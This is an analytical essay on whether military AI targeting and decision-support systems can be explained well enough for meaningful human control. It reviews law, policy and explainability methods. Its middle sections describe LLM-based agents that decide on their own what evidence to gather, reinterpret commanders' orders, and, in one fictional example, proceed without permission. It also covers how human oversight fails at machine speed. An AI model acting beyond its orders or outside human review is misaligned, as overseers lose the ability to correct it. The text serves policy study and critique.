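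The May 2026 reply to Maoz would rely on published measurements instead of the handler's familiarity. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile has to know how accurate it is, how it fails and what rules govern its use, and is accountable for the decision to fire it, but doesn't have to understand its guidance algorithm. The reply argues that AI should meet the same standard. Armed forces would compare an AI component with the existing human targeting process, which has its own rate of civilian harm, and adopt the component only if it did better at the same task under realistic conditions. One such component could check whether the reference data on a target was out of date, a check that might have saved the school in Minab.

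One advantage of this approach is that it compares machines with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes and can't always explain them. Another is that it gives testers something to measure now, before neuroscientists or philosophers settle what a machine's intention would be. The reply also praises research that looks inside models, but would treat any explanation of a system's reasons as a hypothesis until tests support it.

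Tests also have limits. If a system makes no serious error in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. (At an error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) An army making 1,000 strikes a day could therefore still make about three serious errors daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war. Wood concedes that training cannot include every scenario from every angle in every kind of weather, and testing cannot either.

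A low error rate also does not identify which case will go wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, illustrate this with AI that detects nuclear missile launches. A highly accurate system could still raise a false alarm, and one could be enough to start a nuclear war. Somebody would therefore have to check each alarm within the 30 minutes or less that a missile takes to arrive. Checking might take as much time as the faster detection had saved.

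A specification gap is even harder to find by testing, because people also have to specify what the tests measure. If the developers of a strike planner forgot that damage to a hospital might help it meet its objective, the people who design its tests may well forget too, especially if they work from the same list of requirements. Testing each component separately doesn't solve this. One test could confirm that the planner predicts the destruction of factories correctly, and another that the casualty estimator counts the dead correctly, without anyone checking whether the first result depends on the second. The Tomahawk comparison also fails here. Testers can score a guidance algorithm by how far the missile lands from its aim point because someone else chose that point, whereas a system that recommends targets helps to choose it.

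Explanations and tests are therefore most useful together. An explanation can reveal a factor that nobody thought to test, and a test can then establish whether that factor drives the output. Engineers can do much of this before a system enters service, as Wood says, but they can't examine in a laboratory a recommendation that the system will make next month about a particular street. Someone who can still stop the strike needs a way to notice if that recommendation is bad. Their own evidence may be enough, but if it isn't, and the system's test record doesn't cover the case, they need to know the grounds for the recommendation. This claim is weaker than step 2, but it is enough to support the rest of the argument.

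### What approval adds

Step 3, the claim that current systems reveal neither goal nor grounds, is too sweeping. Rule-based programs can reveal both. Even with an opaque model, the goal is often much easier to disclose than the grounds. Developers who built a planner to maximise the chance of destruction know that this is its goal, and could already display "civilian harm not counted" beside the percentage. As for the grounds, Wood and Rebera think that virtually no model trained on large datasets can be fully inspected, even in principle. A neural network may also have learned something other than the goal its developers gave it, in which case the label would be wrong even if they wrote it honestly.

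Some writers argue that approval alone can be control. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that targeting is a command process, whatever software assists it, because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and US Army doctrine makes the commander the final approval authority. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines already run the war. But doctrine determines who is responsible for a decision, and the dispute is about whether that person could have told a good recommendation from a bad one. Having several reviewers offers little protection if they all rely on the same output.

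Operators may also have little incentive to examine the system's advice closely. Amoroso and colleagues draw on +972 Magazine's interviews with Israeli intelligence sources, who said that software had raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said "it really is like a factory" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. An officer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, but can blame the machine after accepting a bad recommendation. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people who have to keep up with machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much and change settings without permission, and will keep at best "an illusion of human control". If that is right, explanations will achieve little unless people also have time to read them and face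 no penalty for rejecting the system's advice.

### Davidovic's argument about agents

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives a reason to doubt that even time and good incentives would be enough. She focuses on agents built on language models, which can call on other software or sensors repeatedly until they reach a goal. Her main example is the fusion of battlefield data. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a system called Lattice that combines feeds from thousands of sensors into one picture. There is no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its core, but Davidovic expects armies to use agents in that role. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

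She argues that the features that make agents useful for this work also displace human judgment. An agent has *initiative*, so it decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. If it has recorded that tree shade once changed a certain vehicle's apparent colour, it may send another sensor to look, or accept a lower level of confidence, without asking anyone. It also does a lot of *interpretation*. When a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent works out what the mismatch means. It also interprets its instructions, including any about when to ask for help.

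Because agents are *goal-directed*, they break an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. The model restates the commander's intention, possibly several times, before it reaches the sensors. Agents also have *dynamic memory*, so what they have recorded affects how they process new information. They may give different advice in two situations that look identical to an officer, who can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

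Davidovic's modest minimum standard is that human judgment must form part of an ordinary explanation of why things turned out as they did. If an AI agent chose which evidence to gather, which to discard and how to interpret the order, then an accurate explanation of why a strike hit one building and not another would mostly be about the agent.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercised their judgment earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that when an agent revises its own plans as circumstances change, those people are too far removed from the outcome for their intentions to explain it. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that the agent makes too many choices too quickly, so the supervisor would need another AI system to monitor it, and would end up judging whether that system was working properly instead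 of judging the target.

The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's report. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but we would look to what the officer left out to explain why an innocent person was charged.

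The comparison is persuasive, but it also suggests a remedy. Just as someone could tell the prosecutor about the alibi, an agent could present its recommendation with a list of the evidence it discarded. It may have discarded thousands of items, most of them rightly, so something has to pick out the few that matter. If another model does this, it too could leave out important evidence. Software could instead rerun the analysis with each discarded report put back one at a time and show the officer any report that changes the recommendation. This would take a lot of computation and miss omissions that matter only in combination, but it would catch a single omission as important as the alibi.

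The prosecutor comparison also makes the older arrangement look better than it was. Commanders have always worked from what their staff chose to show them, but the staff were people who exercised judgment and could answer questions about it. Davidovic's concern is therefore less that commanders lose control than that human judgment is lost among the staff, who do most of the work. An explanation on the commander's screen can't restore that judgment, and to that extent she is right to doubt step 5. However, her argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how officers and agents work together. It also applies most strongly to agents that have all four features. An agent that summarises a fixed set of documents chosen by a person leaves much more of the judgment with the staff.

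Davidovic considers banning such agents from data fusion and battle management but concludes that a ban is unrealistic because armed forces already use them in some forms. She proposes instead to stop treating human judgment as a central safeguard where it can't work, because a nominal human presence draws attention away from measures that could help. She wants new kinds of testing, including tests in real conditions and tests of people and machines together. She also wants guardrails, and she wants parts of the agent's control software to run without a language model interpreting them. For example, ordinary code could halt the agent and summon a person whenever a proposed target lies within 500 metres of a hospital. Finally, she would limit how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. The limit would depend on why that judgment is wanted, whether for safety, responsibility, human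 dignity or the stability of institutions.

### Three accounts of control

Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea of meaningful human control, which developed around autonomous weapons, to decision support. They give people three jobs: catching failures, being accountable and acting as moral agents. Catching failures matters most here. They require that decision-makers be able to check whether what the system has perceived is true, form a considered view of its advice, judge the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they don't accept.

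This requirement is the hardest for an explanation to meet. If a model labelled a truck a missile launcher, the officer would need to see the features behind the label, in a form comparable with the image, and what the strike would probably do to people nearby. A summary of the model's general behaviour would not be enough. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that interfaces should slow users down at high-stakes decisions and that training should teach scepticism as well as how to operate the system. Their account implies that an army with no time for such checks doesn't have control, no matter how many approvals it records.

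Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that this standard defeats the purpose of autonomous systems, because continuous supervision is slow and needs radio links that an enemy can jam. They propose giving a machine the commander's intent and letting it choose the method, as Western armies do with human subordinates under "mission command". In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection exceeds normal limits or if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander, as a soldier would in a "back-brief".

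On this account, an explanation has to cover the machine's performance envelope, the conditions in which it works reliably, before the commander gives any order. After the order, it has to show how the machine has interpreted it and when the machine departs from the plan. The commander does not need the internal reasons for each action. A back-brief, in which the machine restates its order, would also be useful in decision support, because a planner that restated its goal as "maximise the chance of destruction" would reveal that the goal took no account of civilians. But reporting triggers have the same weakness as tests, since they cover only what the commander thought to specify. A strike planner told to report delays and fuel use would not report that its plan relied on a damaged hospital.

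The example also goes less smoothly than Hepworth and colleagues suggest. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it goes ahead without permission. The commander approves partway through the detour. They count this as disciplined initiative, and with a dying soldier on board it probably was. If the vehicle had been armed and had changed its target instead of its route, the late approval would have mattered much less. They say that machines need ethical and technical limits on their freedom, but an example that ends well can't show whether those limits would hold.

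Wood and Rebera argue that control depends on the character and experience of the person who decides whether to use the system at all. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to hold fire, such as that he is bathing. A good officer notices such things without following a rule. They treat this judgment as a resource that fatigue and stress use up, and therefore advise against deploying an opaque system by default, unless it clearly improves matters. They think a commander should use one when she expects that she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the critical decisions. She should first look for a predictable program or a colleague to take over some of the work.

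Explanation has only a supporting role in human control, but a minimum of understanding is still required. No one should deploy a system without knowing what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. An officer who knew that a detector confused fuel tankers with launchers, especially at dusk, could restrict it to daylight and to areas without tankers. To do this, the officer would need a general account of the system's weaknesses in advance, much more than reasons for each output.

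Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of a person's remaining judgment that runs from 100 to 0. They say that someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, or else they delegated too early. A commander who followed that advice would have little judgment left for an attack at midnight. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure how much judgment a person has left, and a tired commander is badly placed to estimate it.

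Another, slower danger is that people lose the skill to judge for themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that working with AI erodes it, partly by teaching them to defer and partly because everyone comes to rely on the same models. Wood and Rebera hope that their default of not deploying will preserve skills, but admit that they have no sure remedy if officers always hand over the same task first. An analyst who has never searched an image without the detector's boxes on it may not learn to recognise a launcher unaided, and would then have little evidence of their own for rejecting the detector's output.

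## What military rules and the law of war require to be explained, and to whom

An officer who has no independent evidence to check a recommendation against depends on what the system can show. A tester also needs explanations to decide beforehand whether the system is fit for service, a lawyer needs them to advise on the strike, and an investigator may need them to work out afterwards what went wrong. The table gives a question that each might ask about the truck or the munitions factory in the earlier examples.

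| Person | When they need an answer | Example question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds or minutes after the output appears | Which part of this photograph made the detector label the truck a launcher? | An explanation of one output |
| Commander | Minutes or hours before approving a strike | What has to happen for the strike to have a 92% chance of success? | The plan's assumptions and the options it beat |
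| Legal adviser | During planning and again before approval | Does the casualty estimate include the hospital, and how old are its figures? | The estimate's sources, dates and method |
| Tester | Before the system enters service and after each update | When does the detector mistake fuel tankers for launchers? | Error rates and an explanation of the whole model |
| Investigator | Weeks or years after the strike | What did the officer's screen show, and which version of the model produced it? | Saved records |

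An explanation that satisfies one of these people may be useless to another. Highlighting the part of the photograph that mattered would help the operator but give the lawyer no information about the hospital. The investigator depends on other people having saved the inputs and the version of the model at the time. If they didn't, running an updated model on the same photograph may give a different score from the one the officer saw.

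Most military rules don't distinguish between these people. They typically require "relevant" people to have an "appropriate" understanding, and leave armed forces to decide who is relevant and how much is appropriate.

### American rules

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that systems must be "traceable", meaning that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" and that its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. The principle covers all of the department's AI, including decision-support systems such as Maven.

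Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is more specific. The January 2023 version requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable to trained operators and to show them the system's status. It also requires the weapon's technologies and data sources to be transparent, auditable and explainable to relevant personnel. The directive applies to weapons, including targeting software inside a weapon whose operator chooses the target, but not to a separate program that puts a truck on a list for a pilot to bomb later.

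*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, identifies a regulatory gap when staff develop targets and notes that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to make meaningful human control its standard and to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop", because that phrase sets no minimum for what the human contributes. Its meaning also depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only "on the loop" if it covers just speed and distance. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in a disjointed form. If so, adopting it openly should be fairly easy, but an officer looking at a ranked list might not notice much difference.

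The principle and the directive bind people who work for the Pentagon, but they are internal policy, so the department can change them. The deputy secretary can also waive the directive's senior-level review of new autonomous weapons for urgent military need. A family whose house was destroyed by an American strike can't enforce either one in court. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, under the defence authorisation act passed in December 2025, waivers as well, but those reports would not cover what officers see on their screens.

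In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, issued a military AI strategy that puts speed first. It calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the military within 30 days of public release, and for contracts that allow "any lawful use". It also accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. The strategy doesn't repeal any directive, but a month gives testers little time to learn how a new model fails unless they already have a good set of test cases to rerun.

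### Allied and international commitments

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. This is a political commitment by the member states that no court enforces.

Britain's rules come closer to what an approving officer needs. Its 2022 defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that designers make this possible. The understanding required varies with a person's role. A general briefing on how neural networks work would not satisfy this requirement, because it would not help the officer understand a particular output. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into mandatory internal direction, known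 as JSP 936. This covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to targeting aids even if they are not weapons.

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, has produced only voluntary commitments. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a text under which relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" the outputs of military AI. Including trust is odd, since an officer who understands a bad output should distrust it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

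### The United Nations text

The UN expert group's negotiations in Geneva are the best record of what governments will accept on explanation, although the group deals with autonomous weapons, so its text doesn't apply to decision support. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not use the word "explainability". It called for "understandable human-machine interfaces", and for testing and training so that people would understand what the weapons could and couldn't do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects also depends on its predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

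The chair's draft of July 2026 contained a paragraph requiring all four. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph. The ICRC treats it, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, as a way to implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. In 2021 it had similarly called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's views influence governments but do not bind them.

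Delegates spent part of the final session discussing these words, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico welcomed them as a foundation for human control and accountability. Australia wanted to add "adequately", so that a system would have to be explainable enough to inform human judgement. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use, and suggested dropping "traceable" because it was too close to "explainable".

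Britain's wording usefully specifies an audience, but it leaves out investigators. Britain defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Investigators need to be able to do this, but a system could give a commander a clear explanation without saving any of the information required.

On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms and clarified what they required. The United Nations transcript of that day also records a small change to the paragraph, under which states would ensure only that the weapons' use and effects "can be understood", because understanding is hard to guarantee. The chair used the same phrase to describe the report that the group adopted the next day. A state could arguably meet that standard by providing an accurate manual, even if no operator had read it.

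Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations record. Austria told a later UN meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

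The review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement did not start negotiations on binding rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a stronger text. For now, a binding duty to explain a targeting recommendation would have to come from the older law of war.

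### Duties that depend on knowing the grounds

The most detailed rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though many of its rules on attack also bind them as customary law. None of these rules mentions explanation, but an attacker can't follow some of them without knowing certain things about an AI system's recommendation.

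Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An officer who sees that a system has scored a person 87 therefore needs to know what the score measures and how often people with that score turn out to be civilians. The officer also needs to know the date of the evidence, because a target's status can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before any attack.

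*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In the munitions factory case, a commander who saw only the 92% figure would unknowingly count damage to the hospital as military advantage.

The duty to take feasible precautions is the one most closely connected with explanation. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. If a screen can show in ten seconds that a target's label rests on a two-year-old photograph, checking the date is feasible for almost anyone. Planning software that hides a less harmful option makes it harder for the commander to choose that option.

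### How decision support can escape weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the best opportunity for testers and lawyers to demand an explanation of the system before lives depend on it.

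Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Software that changes how an army selects targets seems to be part of a method of warfare where staff routinely act on its output. A government can argue that a program which only ranks targets is not covered, because it injures nobody and the bombs used have already passed their own review. The protocol leaves each state to conduct its own reviews, and states rarely publish them.

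A state may review the software and still miss problems that come from later changes or from how it is used. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, because the problem was less their design than how the army used them. They also point out that a model may change after the review. People may also start using it for something else, as Maven's operators did when they experimented with it and turned it to targeting. A lawyer who had approved it for sorting video would not have asked how it ranked targets. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a shift should trigger a fresh review, but somebody has to notice it first, and when the change is gradual, it is hard to tell at what point a new review is due.

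### A right to reasons, or reasonable judgement

Some of these duties seem to entitle a commander to an explanation. The commander has to verify the target and weigh the harm, and can't hand that responsibility to a machine. If an intelligence officer said that a man was a militant but refused to explain why, a careful commander would not order a strike on that basis. Assaad and Dorsey therefore consider models ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can question them about their reasoning.

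The opposing argument is that the law judges commanders by what they did with the information they had. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders must decide based on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" making reasonable use of the available information could have expected. Commanders rely on radar and laboratory results they couldn't explain, and no rule of war forbids this.

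A German case shows how much this standard can excuse. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. An informant had said that only insurgents were present, and Klein had this checked with the informant at least seven times. German prosecutors closed the criminal investigation because Klein had believed, on the information available to him, that no civilians were at the site. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately.

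Klein was able to have someone question the informant, who might have changed his story or admitted what he couldn't see. Asking a model the same question seven times usually produces the same answer, which adds no evidence. To use a score reasonably, a commander has to know something about how reliable it is. For a well-tested detector, the error rate may be enough, but a rating of suspected militants has no reliable error rate if nobody has checked whether the people it rated were militants.

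The law therefore probably requires an explanation only where an officer could feasibly get one and it might change the decision. But this means that an army that buys a system with no explanations gives its commanders less information, and so perhaps reduces what they can be held responsible for. The best counterargument is that the duty of precaution also falls on those who plan attacks, and that a state shouldn't be able to make verification infeasible by its choice of software. This is persuasive, but courts have not yet tested it on an AI system.

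Any right to an explanation under these rules belongs to the commander, not to the person under attack. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Secrecy

Secrecy can block an explanation that the software could give. An officer without clearance for the intercepted call that raised a man's score may see only a note that a sensitive source exists. People outside the armed forces generally learn much less. In a book that DiNapoli cites, the law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box" because government secrecy surrounds an opaque algorithm.

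A US lawsuit shows how hard it is to find out through the courts whether an algorithm has marked someone to be killed. Two journalists sued the government in 2017, and neither found out. One was Ahmad Zaidan of Al Jazeera. Leaked documents about Skynet, the program that scored phone users in Pakistan, had named him as a prominent match for a terrorist courier. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he could not plausibly show that the match had put him on a list of people to be killed. The judge allowed the other journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, to proceed, but dismissed his claim too after the government invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets.

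Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew that a detector relied on a truck's length could disguise launchers as something shorter. Companies also want to protect their code. Britain's defence policy calls absolute transparency neither desirable nor practicable, but promises as much openness about what its systems do as national security allows. These reasons are weaker for withholding the error rate of a version no longer in use, or the checks that staff had to make before accepting its output. Legislators and independent testers with clearance could examine the rest in private, though the public would have to trust their conclusions.

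### Explanation before purchase and time before approval

A government has more power over a supplier before it signs a contract than afterwards. During procurement, officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact, according to a briefing announcement from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Assaad and Dorsey want states to make proof of legal compliance a condition of purchase and to require explainability and auditability in the design from the start.

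Taken strictly, a ban on opaque models would rule out most modern image detectors. An army might then use a simpler model that its officers could follow but that mistook more tankers for launchers, and more civilians would die. The requirement is also easy to satisfy badly, because a supplier can add a window of plausible reasons to almost any product, and a buyer who asks only whether it "provides explanations" will accept them. A contract could instead require the supplier to show that officers using the explanations catch more planted errors than officers without them. These tests would take time and have to be repeated after major updates, which fits poorly with a 30-day target for fielding new models.

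Another proposal is to give people time to use the explanation. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that interfaces slow users down at high-stakes decisions. This could become a rule that nobody may approve a strike until, say, 30 minutes after receiving the file. Studying 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work. If everyone in the targeting cell of roughly 20 people described earlier worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 240 hours, or about 14 minutes per target, with no time for anything else. The army would have to hire more people or strike fewer targets, and supporters of the rule may see either as an advantage.

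The more serious objection is that some strikes can't be delayed. A launcher may fire or drive off within minutes, and soldiers under attack can't wait for a timer. Any workable rule would need an exception for such cases, and staff under pressure to produce targets would have a reason to describe more of them as urgent. The rule makes most sense for buildings and other fixed targets that staff select days in advance, where a half-hour delay matters little. Even there, an officer could get around the delay by opening ten files at once and letting the timers run together.

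## Explaining target recognition: highlighted features, examples and counterfactuals

Giving an analyst half an hour to review a target file helps only if the file contains something to check. If a detector labels a truck as a missile launcher, the analyst can study the photograph again, but that doesn't show what in the image led the network to that label. Many explainability methods address this with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Others retrieve similar training images, describe the network's behaviour in words, or work out what change to the input would have produced a different label.

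### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image by their contribution to a score. The simplest way to make one is to cover parts of the photograph in turn, as described earlier. If the launcher score is 0.90 on the original and 0.40 with the cab covered, the patch over the cab is assigned the drop of 0.50. The software then gives each pixel the average drop from all the patches that covered it. A related method, RISE, covers many random parts at once and highlights the pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high. Neither method needs access to the network's internals, so a buyer can use either one on a supplier's model.

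Covering part of an image can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes an aerial photograph that a network scored 0.90 for farmland. Covering some of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the score to 0.99. When most of the picture was black, the score was still 0.38. Black is even less realistic in a thermal image, where a reading of zero has no physical meaning.

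Grad-CAM makes a heat map without covering anything. It uses the internal maps that an image network computes, each of which responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a wheel. For every map, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the launcher score, meaning how much the score would rise if the map's activity increased slightly at each position. It averages these gradients to get one weight per map, adds the maps together in proportion to their weights, and keeps only the positive values:

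weight of map *p* = average over all positions of ∂(score)/∂(activity of map *p*)

heat map = max(0, sum over *p* of weight × map *p*)

Grad-CAM's averaging can merge separate objects. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one. An analyst who saw only one of five launchers highlighted might wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other four.

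Explaining a detector's output takes a further step because the detector draws many boxes, and the explanation has to apply to a specific box. D-RISE hides random parts of the image and checks whether the detector still draws a similar box with a similar label. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) surveys explanation methods for detectors.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes how an officer might use a heat map. A submarine's classifier gives a nearby vessel a 28% score for "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat". The heat map for the military label highlights the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The heat maps came from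 a real classifier, but the researchers chose the image to make the point. The officer might have spotted the harpoon without the map, but the map showed where to zoom, which is valuable to someone in a hurry. It did not show why the bow raised the score, and a map of a boat with a gun in the same place could look identical.

### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one for inputs close to a particular case. The best-known method for building one is LIME. It divides the photograph into regions, makes many copies with random regions hidden, and records the launcher score for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

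score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

Here each *z* is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if hidden, and *b* is a constant. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. The weights *w* are the explanation. Nobody could follow the whole network, but a weighted sum may approximate it well for small changes to one photograph.

LIME works badly when the thing being identified fills much of the image, as often happens in aerial images. According to Klotz and colleagues, hiding a few regions then barely affects the score, so LIME gives all regions nearly equal weights. This should be less of a problem for a small target, such as a truck in a field, than for the field itself.

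### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a recognition system, the players are the features and the payoff is the score. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ over all *S* ⊆ *N* ∖ {*i*} of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

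*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the score.

Suppose a system scores the truck on two features, its shape and its location near an old launch site.

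| Features present | Target score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vehicle shape alone | 0.50 |
| Location alone | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Shape contributes 0.40 when it is added first and 0.30 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Location contributes 0.50 when added first and 0.40 when added second, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to the full rise of 0.80.

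Location therefore contributes more to the score than the vehicle does. It serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, which here is whether the truck is a launcher. An analyst may reasonably treat location as evidence, but if the target file also lists the launch site as a separate reason for suspicion, the officer counts the same fact twice.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they all work correctly. A surrogate fitted only to the last three rows of the table would assign 0.30 to shape and 0.40 to location, because it describes small changes to this truck. The Shapley values also include the case where both features are missing.

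Deciding what "missing" means is harder, because most models need a value for every feature. SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, fills in missing values from a background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that changing the background dataset changes what the method estimates, and that random sampling adds variation. Suppose every vehicle in the background data stood near an old launch site. "Removing" the truck's location would then replace it with a similar one, so location would get 0 and shape 0.30. The explanation would no longer show that the system uses location as a proxy, even though the system had not changed. A tester should therefore ask the supplier what background data it used.

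### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Some of the clearest evidence that recognition systems rely on proxies comes from synthetic aperture radar, which uses radar echoes to make images of the ground, day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now classify about 99% of the images correctly.

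*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter, meaning echoes from the ground. Using three features leaves only eight combinations to test, compared with more than a million for 20 features. Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit for recognising the vehicle. The network that was most accurate on the test images relied on clutter most, with 50% of the credit going to clutter and 27% to the vehicle. The ground shouldn't indicate which vehicle is parked on it, but in MSTAR the contrast between vehicle and ground differs by vehicle type, in much the same way in the training and test images.

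Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out a square around each vehicle and trained some networks on what remained and others on only the vehicle. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
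| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The results for MSTAR and for familiar scenes show that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles. They don't show how much a network uses that information when the vehicle is also visible, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of image. The results for new scenes give better evidence of this. When networks trained on sandstone and bare soil were tested in factories, cities and woodland, the one given the whole image did worse than the one given only the vehicle, so the background must have made it less accurate. Even the vehicle-only network was wrong about 69% of the time, so removing the background would not make such a system fit for use.

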